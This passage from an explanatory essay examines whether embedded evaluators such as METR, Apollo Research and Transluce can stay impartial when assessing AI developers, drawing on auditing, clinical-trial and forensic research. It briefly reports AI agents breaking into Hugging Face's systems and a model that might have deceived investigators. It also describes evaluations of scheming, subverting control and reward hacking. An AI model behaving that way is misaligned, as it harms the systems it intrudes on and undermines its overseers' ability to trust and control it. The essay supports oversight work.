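The second followed a break-in during the summer, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR published a report on 26 August. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post hostile to METR, lists the conditions of the work, many of which METR had disclosed itself. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, on data that OpenAI had assembled. For their first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the full set on their third visit. They also used about $400,000 of donated credits to run an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and acknowledged that it could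 have deceived them. By agreement, they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators therefore got OpenAI's view of the incident first, which is the framing problem described at the start, though they could correct for this once they had the full set.

In September, the companies promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Within a week, more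 than 100 people had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomed these pledges and similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and asked for access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees".

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

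A week later, METR published the results of three weeks of testing at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had tested the company's monitoring. On 5 November, METR published two documents from its work at Anthropic. One assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and the other reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of that speedup.

OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms:

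- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is to check four claims. They are that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

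- Transluce is to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

### What the agreements allow

Three of these arrangements are publicly documented in enough detail to compare. The terms in the table come from METR, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and coverage by Mowshowitz and EconoTimes. Apollo's payment entry is its general policy, from *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

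| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | 6 people | Number not announced |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Payment | METR says it takes no funding from leading developers | Apollo generally asks for a market rate, never tied to the result | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
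| Describing limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce may report refused requests and how they affected its conclusions |

All three evaluators can tell readers that something is missing.

Apollo's and Transluce's terms differ most on payment. Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. To guard against bias, it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and takes staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Transluce takes no money for the pilot. Comparing their reports won't show whether payment makes evaluators much more lenient, because the two groups are examining different things.

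Some less prominent terms matter more for bias. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A host has good reason to keep out someone who might leak its secrets, but it could use the same power to turn away a known critic.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. During the six weeks, Transluce will therefore be judging a company with which it still has to negotiate the 2027 assessment, much like the agents in Moore's second experiment who hoped for future business.

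Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that nobody reads the monitor's alerts at weekends. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The report would then be milder than the evaluator's own opinion, even though she had not been lenient.

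Conflicts of interest from job offers have received less attention. Transluce's published terms include no cooling-off period, so they would not stop an evaluator from joining OpenAI the week after the pilot. Transluce will document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this standard covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

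### How employee-like is the access?

Anthropic describes METR's access as employee-like, but Transluce says its own access at OpenAI is not. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar complaints from other researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

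OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

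The dispute continued after the work began. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Narrow access could reduce some biases and increase others. An evaluator who may speak only to approved staff will probably make fewer friends at the company and, without Slack, feel less like a colleague. But the company will choose everyone she hears from, and she will need its goodwill for every extra request. OpenAI's pilots may therefore carry less risk of bias from group membership and familiarity than METR's work at Anthropic, but more from framing and dependence.

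### Ties between evaluators and developers

Many evaluators had connections to the companies before being embedded there. In the clearest example, METR disclosed that one of the evaluators in its autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, as Bak-Coleman notes. METR could still truthfully answer "No" when asked whether any of its evaluators also worked for Anthropic.

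That disclosure shows a conflict of interest, but not that the conflict changed the assessment. Several people worked on the assessment, and the evaluator concerned may have had little influence on the conclusions or may have taken extra care. Still, METR could have avoided the question by taking that person off the project. Apollo's rule on financial interests might not have covered the case, since a hoped-for job is not yet a financial interest in the usual sense.

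People also move from AI developers to outside evaluators. Bak-Coleman describes a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and is credited in a METR report evaluating OpenAI, and a former OpenAI consultant who co-wrote a Transluce report on one of the models he had worked on. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Former employees know where a company's problems are likely to be, and some leave because they disagree with it, but they may also still identify with their old colleagues.

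Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended.

Goodfire's ties are commercial. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI, which Goodfire is now assessing, reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment closely resembles contract work for OpenAI. Anthropic's investment and a possible offer from OpenAI could bias a report in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

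Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains more broadly that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluation groups, and that staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose members have long worried about AI. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had funded the groups that inspect oil companies. The comparison is a fair test of whether the evaluation groups appear independent. It is a weaker guide to whether they will be lenient, because many of these donors gave because they thought AI was dangerous, which could make the groups they fund stricter.

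His complaint does show a practical difficulty with second opinions, which is that the evaluators may have ties to each other. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR and Transluce reached the same reassuring conclusion about a company, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if the two groups had no connection.

According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are probably true, but they don't make the ties harmless. They explain why the ties exist and why a rule against any personal connection would exclude many of the most capable evaluators.

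### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges made the sharpest attack on METR's independence in September, a month before METR's team received its new access. He cites METR's disclosed social ties to AI company staff and makes four other arguments.

Gyges's first point concerns money. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which he values in the millions of dollars. He also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Part of that money came through another organisation, and Gyges concedes he cannot prove anyone intended it for METR.

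METR told Axios that it takes no funding from leading developers, and it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The credits that OpenAI donated for the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of that amount, so losing such gifts would not threaten METR's survival, though it might make particular projects impossible. Evidence from other fields on payment mostly concerns fees that an evaluator needs to stay in business, so METR's position looks safer.

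Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Small size, though not itself a bias, makes the team more dependent on its host. Six people can't search a company that large without asking its staff where to look.

His other two arguments are that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know the company could remove them if they made trouble. So he rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work for the government and can bring serious penalties.

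He is right about the difference, and it is his strongest point, but the deference among New York bank examiners suggests that legal authority alone would not be enough.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR already has an internal test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of any possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is a good one, but METR applies it to itself, and evaluators may be as overconfident about their own impartiality as the forensic experts were.

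### Signs in both directions

Embedded evaluators have found and published previously unknown weaknesses in safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that they don't just repeat what their hosts tell them.

These findings are weaker evidence against leniency than they may seem, because the companies had invited the evaluators to find such weaknesses. Engineers who ask an evaluator to break a monitor are usually pleased when she succeeds, and the company can then repair it. The published findings also don't show how many weaknesses an evaluator missed or decided weren't worth reporting. Friendship is more likely to affect an evaluator's judgment when she has to say whether the company as a whole is safe enough, because her hosts have more to lose from that answer.

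METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a better test, because it judges the company's own conclusions. On the question that matters most to the public, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set. An evaluator who wanted to avoid any friction with the company would probably have left that out. Still, a mildly lenient evaluator could have written the same review as an impartial one.

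METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research caused considerable alarm, and NPR reports that some people in the field called for new regulation after reading it. A lenient report seems unlikely to have had that effect. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company's AI is making its researchers much faster. It is therefore hard to say whether an evaluator sympathetic to Anthropic would overstate or understate the speedup.

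Apollo's public complaints are a clearer sign of independence. Apollo criticised OpenAI's terms while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation, so fear of losing access had not silenced it. But an organisation can negotiate hard over access while its evaluators become friendly with the developer's engineers. The complaint came from Apollo's head of research, and is little evidence of how its evaluators will grade an ambiguous transcript.

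Other details point towards leniency. According to Ottenheimer, OpenAI gave feedback on the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of the report in the Hugging Face investigation, and the authors incorporated it. Without the earlier draft, outsiders can't tell whether the changes softened any findings.

Outside evaluators accept such feedback too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without embedded access, working only from Anthropic's internal risk report. They made small changes to wording and method after feedback from Anthropic, and said that none of their conclusions changed. Embedding alone therefore can't explain a developer's influence over an evaluator's draft.

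### Why the record cannot settle the question

No published study appears to have compared how embedded and outside AI evaluators assess the same evidence. Without one, readers have to guess what an impartial evaluator would have written, and those who already trust METR will guess differently from those who distrust it.

Two of METR's reviews came close to allowing a comparison between reviewers with different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed one section of Anthropic's August risk report from outside, and METR assessed another section with extensive access to the company's private data. The reviews appeared about two weeks apart. If both teams had reviewed both sections, readers could have seen whether the team with more access was milder. Because the teams reviewed different sections, any difference between their reviews could reflect a difference between the two risks.

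An earlier METR review is not much help in detecting bias either. In May, before its staff had employee-like access, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and in November it reviewed the same section of the August report. But Anthropic's models had changed in between, so the two verdicts could differ and both be correct.

There are also too few cases to test for bias statistically. If each evaluator rated one incident, a study would need about 175 embedded evaluators and 175 outside ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3. By comparison, METR sent one person to Anthropic in March. METR also took part in all four of the best-documented assessments, so even a consistent pattern in them could come from METR's habits rather than from embedding.

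The companies also volunteered for these pilots, and a developer with something serious to hide can refuse to host evaluators or steer them towards the work it is proudest of. OpenAI chose which training run METR would examine and which of its tests Transluce could review, although METR sets its own priorities within that run. If the reports from these pilots are mild, the evaluators may have been lenient, or the companies may have invited them to examine work that was in good order.

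Redaction makes it even harder for outsiders to check an assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. It heavily redacted the embedded team's assessment, which was based on much deeper access. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive, because the reviewers had seen only a written report and had few secrets to reveal, while the embedded team had seen many. But the deeper an evaluator's access goes, the more of her evidence is likely to be confidential, and the harder it becomes for anyone else to reassess it.

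OpenAI's rule on internal models has a similar effect. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. Outside evaluators have the least chance of testing these models themselves. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members will be able to compare them with the public version and see whether OpenAI has removed something important.

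## Does rotating evaluators keep them independent?

Rotation can limit biases that grow with time, such as friendship or complacency, but it can't remove a bias that is present from the first day, as favouritism was in the minimal group experiments. It also means losing the knowledge of each evaluator who leaves.

Financial auditors have argued about this trade-off since the 1970s and have far more data on it than anyone else.

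### The rules for auditors and inspectors

At an accounting firm, a partner leads each audit and answers for its conclusions. American rules from the 1970s made her hand over a client after seven years and let her take it back two years later. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) explains that since 2003 she may serve for at most five years and must then stay away for five. Britain and Canada have the same limits, according to *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality?* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025), while the European Union allows seven years and requires three away. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants can also stay for up to seven years.

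Some countries go further and make companies change the whole accounting firm. Italy does so every nine years. Spain abolished a similar rule in 1995, two years before it would have forced any company to change firms, according to Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* (2014). Governments that dropped such rules mostly cited cost, and Lennox found their reasons unpersuasive. An American regulator raised the idea in 2011, but most of the about 700 comment letters opposed it. The regulator shelved the plan after the House of Representatives threatened to block it, according to Thomson Reuters' *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (2015).

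### Do audits get worse when the auditor stays?

Some of the best evidence that long relationships between auditors and clients do harm comes from Australia before rotation became compulsory. In *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners who had kept a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. They also found some evidence that these partners' clients more often reported profits just above a target. But they found no link between long tenure and unusual accruals. Accruals are amounts recorded before the cash changes hands, such as unpaid sales, and managers can stretch them because they rely on estimates.

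These partners were not assigned at random. Lennox points out that companies that are manipulating their accounts or looking for a more lenient opinion tend to change auditors, and that auditors drop risky clients. Long relationships may therefore look good because the bad ones ended early. Carey and Simnett's result could also come from this kind of selection, if companies got rid of partners who issued warnings and kept those who didn't.

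Compulsory rotation avoids much of this problem because the law sets the date. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang) uses records from China, where accounting firms must report each company's pre-audit profit to the Ministry of Finance. These records show when an auditor made a company correct its figures. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, perhaps because she noticed things her predecessor had missed.

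They were also more frequent in the old partner's last year. Critics of rotation had feared that a partner about to leave would stop trying, but she apparently preferred to fix mistakes before her successor could find them. She still had all her old friendships at the company. If the prospect of a colleague checking her work made her stricter, an AI evaluation group might get some of the same benefit without replacing anyone.

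Two larger studies found little benefit from rotation. Gipper and colleagues followed 3,333 American companies through 3,852 changes of partner from 2008 to 2014. On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's five years or improve when a new one arrived. The study could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets, so it probably didn't miss a large effect. However, companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a new partner took over. Biswas and colleagues studied Australian companies from 2004 to 2023 and also found no change in audit quality when the partner changed but the accounting firm stayed the same.

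*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that companies' accounts were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two. But the researchers couldn't identify the partners, so they assumed that each one served the full five years. In Gipper's sample, 38% of partner changes came early, so the 2014 study probably misdated the change for many companies.

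These studies may disagree for several reasons. Carey and Simnett saw problems at year eight, which no partner reaches under a five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues suggest that there may be little for rotation to fix after only five years. Large firms also manage the handover carefully. The incoming partner often "shadows" the outgoing one beforehand or works extra hours in the first year.

The choice of measure matters too. Accruals depend on both the honesty of a company's managers and the strictness of its auditor, whereas the auditor decides whether to issue a survival warning or force a correction. The two studies that favour rotation found their effects in such decisions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gipper and colleagues also looked at survival warnings.

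This evidence doesn't establish how often an AI evaluation group should rotate its evaluators. Audit partners divide their time among clients, but an embedded evaluator may see the same engineers every day and grow close to them much sooner. In the factory audits, a single earlier visit was associated with slightly fewer reported violations. If the capture that the New York Fed supervisor saw "within three weeks" is typical, no practical rotation schedule would be fast enough.

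### When rotation backfires

Experiments can assign rotation at random, which the studies of real audits cannot. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, had people play managers and auditors under four sets of rules. These required managers to keep their auditor for a set period, to change auditors after a set period, both, or neither. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased towards management under the two sets of rules that required rotation. Without compulsory rotation, many managers chose to keep the same auditor for a long time and got more favourable reports.

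A guaranteed term without a limit was therefore less effective than rotation. Guaranteed access might free embedded evaluators from worrying about whether they will be invited back, but this result suggests the guarantee should have an end date.

A later experiment found that rotation can make already suspicious auditors less careful. In *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) paired 226 American students anonymously for 20 rounds. In each round, the "manager" chose aggressive or conservative accounts and told the "auditor" which they had chosen, but could lie. The auditor then chose a cheap check or a thorough one. The cheap check was the better choice only if the accounts were conservative.

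Half the auditors kept the same manager and half got a new one every round. Half had to judge how likely the manager was to be honest, and the other half how likely he was to be dishonest. INCP's *Auditor rotation may actually inhibit skepticism* reports how often they chose the cheap check:

| | Judging honesty | Judging dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Same manager throughout | 64% | 54% |
| New manager each round | 53% | 64% |

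Both questions ask for the same information, but people look for different evidence depending on which one they are asked. Bowlin and colleagues think that auditors who knew their manager felt able to judge him and found support for whichever possibility they were considering. Auditors who had just met him felt less able to judge and found little support for either, so those looking for dishonesty saw little sign of it and relaxed. The worst outcome, aggressive accounts with a low-effort check, was also more common when suspicious auditors rotated. It occurred in 38% of their rounds, compared with 25% when they kept the same manager.

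The researchers conclude that asking auditors to look for dishonesty may be a cheaper remedy than rotation. In their results, each remedy worked about equally well alone, but combining them caused problems. Embedded evaluators already approach their work with suspicion, because their job is to find how a safeguard could fail, so rotating them might make them less thorough.

The experiment's design put rotation at a disadvantage, though. Its rotating auditors changed managers after every round and had no time to learn anything, while an evaluator would stay for months. The game was also anonymous, so auditors and managers couldn't become friends, and the experiment left out much of the harm that rotation is meant to prevent. Evaluators can also test a monitor themselves instead of deciding whether to believe the engineer who built it, so the result applies better to reviews of a developer's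 written risk report, where a newcomer has to decide which claims need checking. The researchers recommend that newly rotated auditors try to disprove managers' claims rather than confirm them, and an evaluation group could put that instruction in its handover notes.

### What a cooling-off period adds

Rotation takes an evaluator out of the host's offices, but she may want to come back as an employee. If she knows her placement ends in March, she may start thinking about her next job in January, while she is still assessing the engineers best placed to offer her one. A fixed end date could therefore worsen this conflict of interest. A cooling-off period before she can join the host weakens it, because pleasing the host no longer leads quickly to a job there. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during an assessment would have had much less reason to hold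 them.

Auditors also use "cooling-off period" for the years a partner must spend away from a client before she may lead its audit again. This rule gives her successor time to work without expecting her back, but it doesn't bar her from taking a job with the client.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditing roles, in either direction. An auditor who has just left a developer may still think of its staff as "us", or may have to assess work they contributed to.

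Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, since an evaluator who has worked inside one company could take what she learned to another. The host company will probably ask for a ban on joining competitors for that reason. Protecting the people who rely on the report requires a different ban, on joining the host itself. The host may not want that ban, since evaluators who know its systems make attractive recruits, so the evaluator's own employer would have to insist on it. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI contain neither ban.

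A ban that covered the host and all its competitors would rule out many of the best jobs in AI safety, so some good people would refuse to become evaluators. An evaluation group could limit the ban to the host, or keep paying former staff until the ban ends.

### Who should rotate

Few people can do this work, and even they need time to learn a company. Biswas and colleagues describe interviews in which American audit partners said they needed up to three years to fully understand a new client, and no AI evaluator has been embedded for as long as a year.

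But an AI developer's systems change much faster than a company's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Much of what an evaluator knows about a particular monitor will be out of date before she leaves, so losing that knowledge to rotation matters less. Her knowledge of who runs which system, and whose answers need checking, should stay useful longer. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, partly because evaluators who already know the systems can respond faster after an incident.

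Staggered rotation would keep some of that knowledge. For example, a team of six could replace one member every three months. Each person would stay for 18 months, and five of the six would always have been there for at least three months. If a newcomer needs two months to learn the systems, she would spend a ninth of her stay learning them, compared with a third if everyone left after six months.

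The group can also recall people early. Gipper and colleagues found that companies whose audit partner left before the limit for no obvious reason had been more likely to need corrections to their accounts the year before. So accounting firms seem to remove at least some partners whose audits are poor.

Rotating individual evaluators doesn't change their organisation's incentive to stay on good terms with the developer. In Lennox's example, an accounting firm that expects to earn $10 a year from a client for ten years has $100 to lose by upsetting it, but only $50 if it must leave after five. A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee can still lose future access to the developer, but rotating the whole organisation would leave it with less to lose.

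It would also lose more knowledge. Biswas and colleagues found that when Australian companies changed accounting firm, the quality of their accounts was lower in the first year than in the following four. In the United States, the audit regulator was more likely to find fault with an audit in the first year after such a change. Companies that change firms may already be in trouble, so the new firms' inexperience may explain only part of this. An AI developer could also use rotation as a pretext for removing a strict evaluator, unless the date was fixed in advance.

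Replacing the organisation may not even make evaluators look much more independent. In an experiment described in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, ordinary investors saw no significant difference between changing the firm every five years and changing only the partner. They trusted the auditors more when the company had a strong audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit.

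A third possibility is to leave the embedded evaluator in place and have colleagues who have never worked at the host check her findings. This needs fewer trained people, and the Chinese audits suggest that she would be stricter if she expected the check. But reviewers can pick up her feelings about the host. *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (Salisbury, 2015) describes an experiment in which 119 experienced managers from two large accounting firms reviewed another auditor's decision about the value of a company's stock. Some read that the auditor had found the company's head of accounting "extremely pleasant", and others that she had found him arrogant. The second group wanted a much larger reduction in the stock's value than the first. The researchers think that trying to ignore the remark made it more prominent in the reviewers' minds.

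The reviewer should therefore grade the raw transcripts against the scoring rubric before she sees the embedded evaluator's grades or opinion of the team. She should also choose some of the transcripts herself, since otherwise she can only check the cases the evaluator thought worth sending. Forming her own view first would also help a newcomer during a handover, because if she meets the engineers through her predecessor, she may adopt the predecessor's opinion of them.

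Because the field is so small, review by colleagues looks like the best place to start. Evaluation groups can also rotate staff at staggered times as they train more people, but replacing one evaluation organisation with another makes little sense until several know the same developer well.

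## Can evaluators be kept from knowing whose model they are judging?

An embedded evaluator can't avoid knowing whose model she is judging, but a colleague can grade the transcripts she collects. A colleague who grades them before hearing her opinion still knows which company they came from, unless the evaluation group withholds that too. Doctors, conference organisers and forensic scientists have all tried similar forms of blinding.

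### What assessors miss when they know who had the treatment

The best measurements come from clinical trials in which two people assess the same patients but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, pooled 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most of these left plenty of room for opinion.

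Assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received recorded 26% fewer failures than blinded assessors (984 against 1,335). The gap was 35% among patients who had the new treatment and 18% among the rest, so the new treatment looked better to the unblinded assessors than to the blinded ones.

Researchers usually express this with odds ratios. The odds of failure are failures divided by successes, and the odds ratio is the odds with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. On average, unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of blinded assessors. If a blinded assessor found that a treatment halved the odds of failure (an odds ratio of 0.5), an unblinded one would typically report 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, a cut of about two-thirds.

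*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives figures for three types of subjective outcome:

| What assessors judged | Unblinded compared with blinded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (has the wound healed?) | Odds ratio 0.64 times as large, a 36% exaggeration | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| A rating scale (how severe is the illness?) | Treatment looked better by 0.23 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.40 |
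| Time until an event (when did the disease get worse?) | Hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur, 0.73 times as large, a 27% exaggeration | 0.57 to 0.93 |

The rating scale most resembles a severity score. In the made-up incident from earlier sections, leniency of 0.23 would cut the share of evaluators who send it to the board from 31% to about 23%. This shows only what a bias of that size could do, because an assessor who hopes a drug works is not in quite the same position as an evaluator who likes her hosts.

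Such a bias is hard to spot. The two kinds of assessor agreed about a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias from a trial. Three percent of 200 transcripts is six, and a supervisor who checked 20 of the 200 could easily miss all six.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear link between the size of the bias and how involved the unblinded assessor was in the trial, which they used as a rough sign of how much the assessor wanted the treatment to work. They had too few trials to rule out a link, but the result doesn't support the idea that closer involvement makes assessors more lenient.

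Other research finds no effect of blinding. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared trials with blinded assessors to other trials of the same kind without them. In 46 sets of trials with subjective outcomes, the average ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.00 for harmful side effects across 858 trials, which is relevant because safety evaluators also judge harms.

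But trials with blinded assessors may differ from trials without them in other ways that hide a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge this and still recommend blinding. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patient avoids that problem, so the results of those comparisons deserve more weight. They may not hold for medicine as a whole, since 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure.

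### Reviewers who recognise a name

Reviewers of scientific papers may trust a paper more when they recognize its authors or their employers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested this at a computer science conference in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. Each paper went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a top company's paper had a 50% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who didn't know its origin, it would have about a 68% chance from one who did.

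Some of that gap may come from the bidding process. Reviewers had bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment that avoided this problem. Okike and colleagues, with a journal's help, sent reviewers a made-up paper supposedly by two past presidents of a surgeons' academy. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were more favourable.

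Hiding names may also lead to better decisions. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers that reviewers rejected before the change were later cited more than those they rejected after it, which suggests that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers when they couldn't see names. The papers and reviewers also changed from year to year, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

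AI developers have reputations too. A grader with no ties to Anthropic or OpenAI may still expect one of them to have better safeguards, so blinding could help even outside graders. The bidding results also suggest assigning transcripts at random rather than letting graders choose them.

### Revealing a case in stages

Forensic examiners can't always avoid information that might sway them. To compare two fingerprints, an examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. They changed 17% of their judgements after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

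Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends controlling the order in which examiners receive information, a method known as linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene by itself and records its features, then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that she may revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and must document any changes. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, an expanded version also orders the other relevant information, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing. Irrelevant information, such as the suspect's criminal record, is supposed to be withheld altogether, but Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about it more than 40% of the time.

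Dror also wants one person to collect the evidence and another to analyse it, because an investigator at the scene learns a lot that she doesn't need for comparing prints. He also warns about counting evidence twice. If a DNA analyst knows that a witness has identified the suspect and lets that influence her conclusion, the court hears the witness once directly and again through the analyst. Readers of an AI assessment could make the same mistake if a grader had already heard the embedded evaluator's opinion, because they would treat the two views as independent.

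The 17% figure shows how much irrelevant information can sway an expert. It doesn't measure how much of that harm staged disclosure prevents.

### A procedure for grading AI transcripts

An evaluation group could combine these practices:

1. Before the embedded evaluator starts work, graders who have never worked at the host write the scoring rubric and a rule for selecting transcripts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends recording such a plan before testing begins and justifying any later changes.

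2. The embedded evaluator collects transcripts under that rule, for example every one that the monitor flagged and 100 others at random. For each, she fills in a form with facts the graders may need, such as the agent's permissions. She puts her own opinion and the engineers' explanations in a separate file.

3. A coordinator who does no grading replaces the names of the company, its models, its staff and its internal tools with neutral ones.

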